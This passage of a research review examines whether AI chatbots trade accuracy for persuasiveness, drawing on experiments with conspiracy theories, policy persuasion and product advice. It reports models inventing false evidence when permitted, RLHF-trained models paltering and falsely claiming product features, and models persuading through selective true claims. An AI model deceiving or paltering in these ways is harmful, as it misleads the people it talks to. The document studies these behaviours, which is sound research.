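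Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated listeners. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of which arguments change minds with what had persuaded people, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to whether an argument stayed on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. An invented document that looks official might therefore work better on a simulated juror than on a person, especially if the simulated juror is instructed to trust the prosecutor's evidence. Simulations would then overstate how much persuasiveness a model loses with real people when it stops fabricating, although people may also have weaknesses that simulated listeners lack.

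Researchers could measure the tradeoff in human participants with a reward model trained on real opinion changes, like the one in the 2025 study. The model would choose among a chatbot's drafts as before, but each draft would lose points for every claim that failed a fact-check. Randomly assigning participants to chatbots with different penalties, including none, would show how much persuasion declines with each gain in accuracy.

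## Why some models show the tradeoff and others do not

In some comparisons between models, the more persuasive model is less accurate, but in others it is more accurate, so a gain in persuasion does not always reduce accuracy. The result seems to depend on whether the models differ mainly in their knowledge or in how their developers trained them to behave.

### Larger models with the same training

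In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave ten open models the same conversational training, so the models differed mainly in size and in how much text they had already been trained on. They measured scale by the amount of computing used in that earlier training. The table shows six of the models, tested between December 2024 and January 2025.

| Model | Computing, relative to the smallest model | Persuasive effect (points) |
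|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 47 | 4.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 180 | 6.3 |
| Llama 70B | 875 | 8.0 |
| Llama 405B | 5,063 | 8.7 |

Each tenfold increase in computing added 1.83 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Larger models were also more accurate. In the first experiment, 40% of the smallest model's claims were accurate, compared with 74% of the largest model's.

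A model that knows more has more true claims to use, so knowledge could improve both persuasion and accuracy. But larger models also reason and write better, and the comparison can't show how much each ability contributed.

These results don't contradict the experiments in which a prompt made a model more persuasive and less accurate. Let $K$ be how much a model knows and $H$ how strongly its prompt and training push it to persuade. Suppose both make a model more persuasive, but knowledge raises accuracy and the push to persuade lowers it:

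$$P = \alpha K + \beta H, \qquad A = \gamma K - \delta H$$

If $K$ and $H$ vary independently across a group of models, the covariance between persuasion and accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(P, A) = \alpha\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(K) - \beta\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(H)$$

Suppose a unit of knowledge adds 2 points of persuasion and 8 percentage points of accuracy, while a unit of push adds 3 points of persuasion and lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points. Pushing any of these models harder then lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points for each point of persuasion gained. But across the group, persuasion and accuracy rise together if the variance in knowledge is more than 2.25 times the variance in push. The open models had the same conversational training and the same mix of prompts, so knowledge probably varied much more than push.

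### Models that companies trained themselves

The pattern was different among models that companies had post-trained, where a tenfold increase in computing added only 0.32 points of persuasion, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The companies don't disclose how much computing they used, so this figure also relies on outside estimates.

The table shows Hackenburg and colleagues' results for three OpenAI models in March and April 2025, without the reward model.

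| Model | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.5 | about 83% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 | 80% |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | 70% |

GPT-4.5 was wrong slightly more than 30% of the time, about as often as the small Llama model. The rate of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. GPT-4.5 was more accurate in the third experiment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

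GPT-4.5 almost certainly had more factual knowledge than GPT-3.5, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain its errors. GPT-3.5's responses may have contained fewer claims, or vaguer ones that were less likely to be false.

OpenAI's more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, but this pattern didn't hold across companies. In the third experiment, xAI's Grok-3 was the least accurate of four models but only the third most persuasive.

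A company's own post-training can make a substantial difference to how persuasive a model is. The researchers tested Qwen1.5 72B both with their standard training and in the chat version released by its developer, Alibaba. Alibaba's version moved people 8.7 points and the researchers' version 6.3, a difference larger than the estimated gain from ten times as much computing. The two versions of GPT-4o, which also seem to differ only in post-training, suggest that it can change accuracy as well.

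### Four models with permission to lie

In their fourth study of conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models. As in the second study, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence, and the researchers left each developer's safeguards in place.

The table shows what happened when the researchers told the models to argue for the theory. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro during the study, so the Gemini results cover both versions.

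| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused the task in 15.6%, which explains why belief fell. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive an accurate case for a conspiracy theory can be. The 3.6% figure is also hard to compare with the others because the researchers counted only claims that supported the assigned side, and GPT-5.2 probably made few of those.

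Among the three models that usually complied, those with a higher share of false claims were not more persuasive. Gemini's share was more than twice Claude's, but Gemini moved people 7.1 points less. The published intervals imply a 95% range of roughly 1 to 13 points for this gap.

Some of the gap probably comes from the 12% of conversations in which Gemini didn't argue for the theory. If belief fell by 14.4 points whenever a model didn't argue for the theory, as it did with GPT-4o in the third study, then it rose in the other conversations by an average of about 24 points with Claude, 23 with Grok and 20 with Gemini. By this estimate, the three models were about equally persuasive, although one made far fewer false claims than the other two.

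Claude might be a better persuader, which could hide an advantage that lying gives. Comparing each model's results on the two sides helps check this, because general skill should improve both.

| Model | Rise in belief, arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief, arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

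Gemini had the largest effect when arguing against the theories, so it didn't lack skill. If false claims were a large advantage, it should have done especially well when arguing for the theories, but it did worst. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in many ways besides honesty. Still, these results provide no evidence that a model needs to make mostly false claims to persuade people of a conspiracy theory.

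The comparison with GPT-4o looks more like a tradeoff. Given the same permission to invent evidence, Claude, Grok and Gemini were more persuasive than GPT-4o, and a larger share of their claims were false. However, the models in the fourth study also wrote about twice as much, averaging 2,580 words per conversation against about 1,250 for GPT-4o. This could explain why they were more persuasive.

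Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The percentage of people who would post in favour of the theory rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, though each of these increases could be due to chance. It fell by 20.8 points after conversations with GPT-5.2. The models that made the most false claims therefore had no visible advantage on this measure either.

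### The information prompt does not help every model

The tradeoff in the 2025 study came largely from the information prompt, but later experiments suggest that this prompt does not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the same type of prompt with a plain instruction to persuade in two experiments, one with 12,988 people in August 2025 and one with 6,157 people in November 2025.

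The models argued about raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side, compared with a group that received no persuasion.

| Models | August 2025, plain → information prompt | November 2025, plain → information prompt |
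|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | 18.5 → 19.2 | 17.4 → 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 16.4 → 18.2 | 15.9 → 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 17.1 → 12.7 | 20.4 → 11.0 |
| Grok 4 both times | 14.8 → 15.6 | 10.4 → 13.7 |

The information prompt made OpenAI's models less persuasive in both experiments. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but their gains in August were less than a percentage point and could easily be due to chance. The prompt had no clear advantage on average across all the models.

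This conflicts less with the 2025 study than it seems. The table counts only people who ended up on the model's side, not how far people moved on average. Chen and colleagues also recorded agreement on a five-point scale. Converted to a 0–100 scale, the information prompt's average advantage was between 0.1 and 1.6 points, depending on the issue and experiment. That is smaller than the 2.29 points in the 2025 study, but in the same direction. OpenAI's models still did worse with the prompt on the five-point scale.

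Chen and colleagues did not report how accurate the models' claims were, so their study can't show whether accuracy fell. The prompt made earlier OpenAI models less accurate. If it did the same to GPT-5, it made that model worse at both persuasion and accuracy. A campaign using GPT-5 would then face no tradeoff, because it would have no reason to use the prompt.

To look for an explanation, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on their use of each of ten strategies. The models used more sources and numbers when given the information prompt, so they seem to have followed it. But the rating for sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how much people's views shifted. Each extra point went with a shift of 0.007 on the five-point agreement scale (−0.013 to 0.026), compared with 0.379 for calls to action, such as urging someone to contact a representative.

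GPT-5 used calls to action most with the plain prompt, which may be why that combination worked so well. Causation could also run the other way, because a model may wait until someone seems convinced before suggesting a phone call. The ratings measure how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the model made, so they don't directly contradict the earlier finding that making more claims is more persuasive. They do suggest that some models can persuade with methods that depend less on evidence and so put accuracy at less risk.

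### Separating the explanations

The evidence that knowledge explains why some models show the tradeoff is strongest among the open models, which had the same conversational training. Knowledge is a poor explanation for the false claims in the conspiracy study. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 are much more capable than the 2024 version of GPT-4o, but they made false claims more than three times as often when given the same permission to invent evidence.

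On the MASK benchmark, models trained with more computing power tended to know more but to be less honest under pressure, which could reconcile these results. A larger model may be more accurate when its task calls for real facts and less accurate when its instructions encourage it to make things up. Researchers could test this by asking each model neutrally, in a new conversation, whether its claims were true. If a model rejected a claim it had made earlier, lack of knowledge would be an unlikely explanation for the false claim.

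Refusal is easier to separate from the other explanations because researchers can observe it directly. It accounts for most of the difference between GPT-5.2 and the other models in the conspiracy study. But it can't explain why Claude made half as many false claims as Grok, since both nearly always argued for the theory. A developer could discourage a model from inventing evidence without making it refuse to argue for an assigned conclusion. Refusal also can't explain the results on the minimum wage and tuition fees, where the models almost always argued the side they were given.

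Developer training is harder to test as an explanation because it can affect refusals, honesty, tone and reply length, and companies rarely disclose what they changed. The two versions of Qwen1.5 72B show that the training mattered for persuasion, but not which part of it was responsible.

Longer replies could also make a model less accurate if it runs out of good claims, as David Rand suggested to Science News in December 2025. But length doesn't determine how persuasive a model is. In the November 2025 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more persuasive on average than GPT-5, though it wrote a median of 769 words per conversation and GPT-5 wrote 1,096.

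One model can make more claims than another and still be more accurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the newer model made far more claims per message than the average in the 2025 study, yet a larger share were accurate (95.7%, compared with 81%). The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a newer model can make many claims without the accuracy losses seen in 2025.

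Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the information prompt to several newer models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that their accuracy varied widely. Since the models had the same type of prompt, the differences must come largely from the models themselves, including how many claims each one made. Asking every model for the same number of claims on the same issues would show how much of the variation comes from the number of claims.

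## Misleading people with true claims

A chatbot could score 100% on claim accuracy and still leave people believing something false. Fact-checkers rate each claim separately, so the score doesn't cover what the chatbot left out or what its claims suggest together. Remedies that target individual claims don't address these problems either.

### How paltering works

Paltering is the active use of truthful statements to mislead. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from stating something false and from staying silent while someone else makes a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a car has twice failed to start and needed a mechanic. When a buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems, the owner replies that it started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit.

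Costello and colleagues describe three ways a chatbot could mislead people with true claims. The table illustrates them with an invented chatbot that argues a phone company is hiding the harm done by a new mast.

| Form | What the chatbot says | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | "A study found more headaches near masts." | Nine larger studies found no difference. |
| Missing context | "Four people near the mast developed cancer last year." | Four is normal for an area of that size. |
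| Suggestive juxtaposition | "The mast went live in January. School absences doubled in February." | Absences double every February because of flu. |

Selection can have a large effect even when each fact is weak. Suppose there are 20 equally strong facts about whether a bus lane will shorten journeys, ten on each side. Each favourable fact multiplies the odds by 1.2, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.2. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all 20 facts stays at 50%. Someone who hears only the ten favourable ones, and takes them for a fair sample, ends up with odds of

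$$1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$$

or a probability of about 86%.

### Persuasion in the most accurate conversations

In the first three conspiracy studies, GPT-4o argued for theories that were nearly all false. Costello and colleagues examined the quarter of these conversations in which the model's claims were most accurate on average.

| | Study 1: safeguards removed | Study 2: standard model | Study 3: accuracy instruction |
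|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief, all conversations (points) | 13.6 | 11.9 | 4.55 |
| Rise in belief, most accurate quarter (points) | 10.7 | 11.5 | 5.12 |
| Number of conversations in that quarter | 132 | 97 | 94 |

The most accurate conversations were nearly as persuasive as the average one in the first study, and about as persuasive in the other two. The researchers suggest that the model was paltering, which means misleading people with true claims.

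These conversations may still have included false claims. For example, nine claims scoring 95 and one scoring 10 average 86.5, and the one false claim might account for much of the persuasion. The researchers also didn't plan this analysis in advance, and the model may have been most accurate when the theory had some truth behind it. The result therefore shows that belief can rise substantially in conversations with few false claims, but not how persuasive GPT-4o would have been if it had argued for the same theories without any.

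### Evidence from negotiations and Facebook

Rogers and colleagues compared paltering with lying. They had 80 students play the owner of a piece of land and negotiate with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When the seller asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying, for example, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

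| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial development | Average lowest price the seller would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Paltering | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

Paltering misled sellers almost as effectively as lying, and the differences between the two could be due to chance. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth. Their trust in liars and palterers then fell sharply.

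Other researchers have accused one of the study's authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors said she did not collect the data for the negotiation experiment, and the fourth didn't know.

True but misleading material can also do more total harm than false material because more people see it. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with machine learning to estimate the effects of 13,206 links. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false discouraged vaccination more per view. But Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times the total effect of the flagged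 posts.

An unflagged Chicago Tribune article described a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, and it got over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a University of Minnesota news report. The journalists may not have meant to mislead anyone, so this isn't necessarily paltering, and unflagged content isn't always accurate. But a company that checks only whether its chatbot's claims are false could have the same problem, because misleading true claims would pass the check and reach users.

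### Persuading a judge who isn't deceived

A persuader can strongly influence a listener by choosing which evidence to produce, even when the listener knows exactly how the persuader chose it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor designs the investigation but is legally required to report the result fully and truthfully.

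Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent.

| | Convicted | Acquitted |
|---|---|---|
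| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

The probability of conviction is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$$

and the probability that a defendant is guilty, given an incriminating result, is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

which is just enough for the judge to convict.

The judge is not deceived, since she knows how the investigation works and that half the people she convicts are innocent. But she gains nothing from the evidence, because she makes the right decision in 70 of 100 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

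Her average belief stays the same, at 30%, as a rational listener's always does. She puts the probability of guilt at 50% in the 60 cases with an incriminating result and at 0% in the other 40. A study that measured only the average change in belief would therefore find no persuasive effect, although convictions rose from 0% to 60%.

Chatbot users are in a weaker position than this judge because they don't see how the chatbot selects its evidence. Suppose the prosecutor could secretly run the same test twice, with independent results, and report only an incriminating one. Sixty-seven percent of innocent defendants would get at least one incriminating result. If the judge thought there had been only one test, she would convict 77% of all defendants. She would still believe that half of those she convicted were guilty, when the true figure was 39%, so she would now be deceived even though every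 result she heard was genuine.

The participants in the conspiracy studies also seem to have lacked the judge's protection. They became more confident in theories that are nearly all false, whereas a rational listener who understood how the chatbot chose its evidence would, on average, have become less confident.

### Why chatbot users can't force disclosure

In some markets, buyers can defeat selective disclosure by assuming the worst. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who can hide information about a product but can't misreport it. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes it is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

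For example, suppose inspectors rate used cars from 1 to 5, with each rating equally common. If every seller hid the rating, buyers would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would reveal theirs. Buyers would then expect a hidden rating to average 2, so sellers with a 3 would reveal theirs too. The remaining hidden ratings would average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also reveal theirs. Only sellers with a 1 would gain nothing by revealing it, so buyers would infer that any hidden rating was a 1.

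This works because buyers know that every car has a rating. Someone asking a chatbot about a tax policy usually doesn't know which studies exist, and any short reply has to leave out most of them, so they have little reason to be suspicious when a particular study is missing. They may not even know that the chatbot is arguing for one side.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that if tests are sometimes inconclusive, a seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one whose test was inconclusive. Suppose half of 100 cars are good and 80% of tests are inconclusive. Only ten sellers can prove that their car is good. The other 90 stay silent, and 40 of them have good cars, so silence lowers the probability that a car is good only from 50% to 44%.

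Asking for the strongest evidence against a chatbot's position can help a user avoid being misled. Rogers and colleagues describe earlier research in which negotiators were much more likely to reveal a problem when asked about it directly. A chatbot instructed to persuade might still palter in its answer, as the car owner did.

### Does training make models palter more?

The best-known evidence that language models can palter, or mislead people with true claims, comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training that rewards answers people rate highly. The models helped customers choose products in a simulated shop, and another model judged whether each reply contained paltering.

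Training made customers more satisfied, but paltering increased by 57.8% and became more harmful. It lowered the estimated value of a customer's choice by 0.49 on the study's scale before training and by 0.89 afterwards. This made it the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language in the study, ahead of claims without evidence, which lowered the value by 0.53 after training.

The increase in paltering was much smaller in two broader tests, at 7.9% for general advice and 4.1% for political questions. Paltering is also hard to identify reliably. In the researchers' checks, human raters' agreement on the different kinds of misleading language ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judging model matched the majority view 70–90% of the time, but a majority view is less informative when raters disagree this much.

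After training, the models both lied and paltered more. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, one model falsely claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. The training rewarded satisfaction and didn't separately penalise false claims, so the study can't show what happens when developers reward persuasion and penalise only false claims.

Rewarding a model for persuasion and penalizing it for false claims could encourage paltering, which means misleading people with true claims. Suppose a false claim moves a listener 4 points and a misleading true claim moves the listener 3. Without a penalty, the model earns more for the false claim. With a penalty of 2 points for each false claim, it earns 2 for the false claim and 3 for the misleading true one. The model's accuracy score would improve, but the listener would still end up with a false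 belief.

Assigning a model a side may also increase paltering without further training. When Liang and colleagues added a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to political questions, the share of Llama 3.3 70B's answers that contained paltering rose from 0% to 19%.

Cheng and You come closer to training a model in selective disclosure, using a setup based on Bayesian persuasion. Their small Llama model became about as persuasive as much larger ones. But the reward depended on the listener's final position, not on whether the messages were true, so the gains could have come from better selection of what to disclose, false claims or both.

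### Scoring the whole message

Researchers could detect paltering by listing the most important facts on both sides of an issue before a conversation, then checking which ones the chatbot left out. Some accuracy checkers already look for omissions to a limited extent. In the election experiments, for example, the search model gave selective claims lower scores.

Researchers could measure how much a chatbot's persuasion depends on omissions by telling people the omitted facts after the conversation and seeing how far their opinions move back. Counting omissions isn't enough, because every short message has many and most don't matter. Suppose a chatbot raises support for a policy by 8 points, and the omitted facts then lower it by 6. If the same facts lower support by only 1 point among people who first heard a balanced case, about 5 of the original 8 points depended on the omissions.

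Researchers could also test what listeners believe about related facts. After the conversation about the phone mast, they could ask how many cancer cases are normal for an area of that size and compare the answers with a control group's. The belief misalignment score that Abdulhai and colleagues used for house sales works similarly. This method doesn't require raters to agree on what counts as paltering, but it depends on asking the right questions. A listener could know the normal number of cancer cases and still believe that the mast caused the school absences.

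Policy opinions have no correct value, but researchers can compare them with what people think after careful discussion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) does this using deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts with competing views. The organisers measure the participants' opinions before and after.

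Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, either about policies from four earlier polls or, in the control group, about travel. Across 65 proposals, the opinions of people who discussed policy with a model tended to move in the same direction as opinions had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern. However, the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a 0–10 scale, and the models did not.

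The researchers hadn't told the models to persuade anyone, so these results provide little evidence about persuasive chatbots. A persuader's score on the benchmark would also depend mainly on which side it was assigned. If a deliberative poll increased support for a carbon tax, a chatbot arguing against the tax would score badly even if it made a fair case, and one arguing for it could score well by paltering. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, partly because similar changes in opinion can come from very different kinds of influence.

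### Does the tradeoff return?

A rule against misleading people is stricter than a rule against false claims, so it can only lower a persuader's maximum effect or leave it unchanged. The bus lane example illustrates how large the loss might be. The table shows how confident someone who starts at 50% would be after hearing only the favourable facts, and after hearing all 20.

| Facts for and against | Hears only favourable facts | Hears all the facts | Cost of telling the whole story (points) |
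|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for, 14 against | 75% | 19% | 56 |
| 10 for, 10 against | 86% | 50% | 36 |
| 14 for, 6 against | 93% | 81% | 12 |
| 20 for, none against | 97% | 97% | 0 |

In this example, the loss in persuasion from not misleading listeners is larger when most of the facts are against the chatbot's position, but it is already 36 points when the evidence is evenly balanced. Accuracy alone probably reduces persuasion little on many balanced policy questions, because both sides have plenty of true claims to use. A chatbot could therefore be accurate and persuasive on both sides of such a question, but only by giving each listener a one-sided picture. The loss from not misleading listeners would be smaller if they knew that the chatbot was arguing for one side and allowed for it.

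When the conclusion is false, persuasion and accuracy conflict partly by definition. Nearly all the conspiracy theories were false, so a measure based on how close people's beliefs are to the truth would count almost all of GPT-4o's success in promoting them as misleading, however accurate the individual claims were. Better training can't make a model keep persuading people of a false belief while also moving them closer to the truth.

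Persuading people of a true conclusion can also inform them, at least until they become more confident than the evidence justifies. Sales are often a mixed case, because a house has good and bad features. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations made the simulated house sellers much less misleading with almost no loss of success, so current models may mislead people more than persuasion requires.

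## How accurate human persuaders are

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, with an average score of 77 out of 100. Whether such a chatbot raises or lowers the quality of political argument depends on what people would otherwise have heard. Suppose it makes ten claims to a voter, and eight are accurate. If it replaces a leaflet with five claims, three of them accurate, the voter hears five more true claims and the same number of false ones. If it replaces a chat with a careful neighbour who makes two true claims, the voter hears six more true claims and two more false ones. If the voter would otherwise have watched football, the chatbot adds eight true claims and two false ones.

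Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that people often overlook the comparison with human persuaders when they interpret research on chatbots. He accepts that persuasive chatbots make inaccurate claims, but points out that political adverts are also full of spin and cherry-picking. He still thinks people should want chatbots to do better than the average advert.

Total exposure to false claims also depends on audience size, and far fewer people will discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes than will watch a 30-second advert. If a million people watch an advert with one false claim, that makes a million exposures, compared with 70,000 if a chatbot makes seven false claims to each of 10,000 people.

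### Debaters, canvassers and AI models

In the most direct comparison, the 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the same automated fact-checker on messages from humans and AI models. The humans included ordinary people recruited online, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, competitive debaters, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. Replacing canvassers with AI could therefore make a campaign's claims more or less accurate, depending on the model.

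The human scores may overstate how accurate people are. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. Made-up stories, such as one about an aunt who waited nine hours in A&E, usually don't lower an accuracy score. People may also make vaguer, safer claims than AI models do.

The chat interface could also have affected human accuracy. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser who would normally paste in a prepared statistic had to retype it, approximate it from memory or leave it out.

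### The share and the number of false claims

AI models make many more claims than people do, so they can be more accurate and still make more false claims. The claim counts in this table come from the 2026 study, but the error rates are invented.

| Persuader | Claims per conversation | Invented error rate | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 3 | 20% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
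| Debaters after coaching | 4.6 | 20% | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| AI with human length and speed | 12 | 10% | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| Unlimited AI | 37 | 10% | 3.7 | 33.3 |

In this example, the unlimited AI's claims are wrong half as often as the debaters' claims, but it makes about six times as many false claims as they did before coaching. To match their 0.6 false claims, it would have to be more than 98% accurate.

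The gap narrows somewhat if a campaign wants to shift opinion by a fixed amount, because the AI needs fewer conversations. Unlimited AI moved people about 14 points and the uncoached debaters about 8, so it would take about 1.75 debater conversations to produce the same shift as one AI conversation. With the invented error rates, those 1.75 conversations would contain about one false claim, compared with 3.7 in the AI conversation.

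The number of false claims matters most when a single one can do harm, as when a voter is misled into thinking she can't claim a benefit. The share of claims that are false matters more when people weigh a case as a whole, since the true claims can outweigh the false ones. But people may not absorb 33 true claims in one conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters most.

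### Did coaching make debaters less accurate?

Coached debaters made 54% more claims, but the estimated 1.0-point rise in their persuasive effect (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5) could be due to chance. At the earlier rate of 2.6 points per doubling of claims, 54% more claims should add about 1.6 points. The interval includes both that gain and zero.

The main paper doesn't report whether the debaters' accuracy changed. That would be worth knowing because the coaching tool showed debaters what the AI would have written, so it worked somewhat like an information prompt for humans. If their accuracy fell, it could be because people also make worse claims when they try to make more of them, or because the debaters copied the AI's mistakes. If it held steady, that would be only weak evidence that humans avoid the tradeoff, since a well-prepared debater probably wouldn't run out of facts in going from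 3 claims to 4.6.

The persuasion tournament could provide another test. Picking the most persuasive people resembles using a reward model to pick the most persuasive replies, which slightly lowered the open models' accuracy. If selection affects humans the same way, the tournament winners should be less accurate than the ordinary participants. Hackenburg and colleagues have released measures computed from the transcripts, so other researchers may be able to check both predictions.

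### Why fact-checkers' scorecards can't settle it

Outside experiments, the best-known records of politicians' accuracy come from fact-checking organisations such as PolitiFact, which rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports that among claims checked by both PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*, each rated more than 60% mostly or totally false. Fact-checkers choose which claims to check and have good reason to choose doubtful ones, so comparing this figure with the chatbots' 19% does not show that politicians are three times as inaccurate.

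Suppose a politician makes 1,000 checkable claims, of which 100 are false. If fact-checkers examine 10% of the false claims and 1% of the true ones, they rate 10 false claims and 9 true ones, and the politician's scorecard is 53% false. Suppose a rival has an identical record but is more famous, so fact-checkers examine 5% of her true claims and still 10% of her false ones. They rate 10 false claims and 45 true ones, and her scorecard is 18% false. The first politician looks about three times as dishonest as the rival, even though they are equally accurate.

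Most politicians have no recent fact-checking ratings. Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, followed 1,169 American state legislators for about ten weeks before the 2012 election, and PolitiFact rated only 26 of them. Eighteen legislators, 69% of those rated and 1.5% of the whole group, received a rating of "half true" or worse. Neither percentage estimates how often legislators say false things. Nyhan and Reifler considered it infeasible to check every statement, partly because researchers never see most of them.

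PolitiFact also uses a different standard from the chatbot studies. Its "half true" rating covers claims that are partly accurate but leave out important details, so a politician can get a poor rating for misleading people with true statements.

Running the chatbot studies' automated checker on a random sample of adverts, leaflets and speeches would give a fairer baseline, but such published comparisons are hard to find. Researchers would also need to count the claims, because an advert made of slogans may contain almost nothing to check. Vargiu and Nai note that the chatbots in the election experiments argued politely and with evidence, qualities people often find lacking in human political debate.

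### Does falsehood pay for politicians?

A politician has little electoral reason to be accurate if false claims win support and corrections don't take it away. Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020), in *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, tested whether this happens with 2,480 French voters during the 2017 presidential campaign. They showed one group misleading statements by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, about the refugee crisis, another group official facts on the same subject, and a third group both.

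Le Pen's statements were highly persuasive. The official facts corrected voters' factual beliefs but did not change their policy conclusions or their support for her. Even voters who saw only the official facts did not support her any less. Barrera and colleagues think the main reason is that the facts drew attention to immigration, which presumably helped a candidate who campaigned on it.

The experiment shows that misleading claims can win support and that correcting them may not reverse the gain. But no group saw an equally forceful case for Le Pen's policies made from true claims, so the experiment doesn't show that she needed the misleading ones.

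Nyhan and colleagues ran two similar experiments on Donald Trump's claims during the 2016 US campaign. In one, about 4,200 people read either an article about birdwatching or one of several versions of an article about Trump's convention speech, in which he described an epidemic of violent crime. Some versions added FBI statistics showing a long-term fall in crime, and some of those also included Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, dismissing the statistics.

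In one of the two samples, Trump supporters who saw no correction rated the change in crime at 4.17 on average, on a five-point scale where higher numbers meant a larger increase. Correcting the claim with FBI statistics made their beliefs more accurate, lowering the average to 3.31, or to about 3.6 when Manafort dismissed the statistics. Reading Trump's claim without a correction didn't make their beliefs less accurate, perhaps because most had already heard it.

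The correction had no statistically significant effect on how favourably they viewed Trump. But the estimates were negative in both samples, and their average was a fall of about 4 points on a 0–100 scale, with an interval from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 1. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a modest loss of favourability, though any loss would probably be small, since Coppock et al. (2023), reviewing earlier research, describe the effects of fact-checks on attitudes towards politicians as "minuscule at best".

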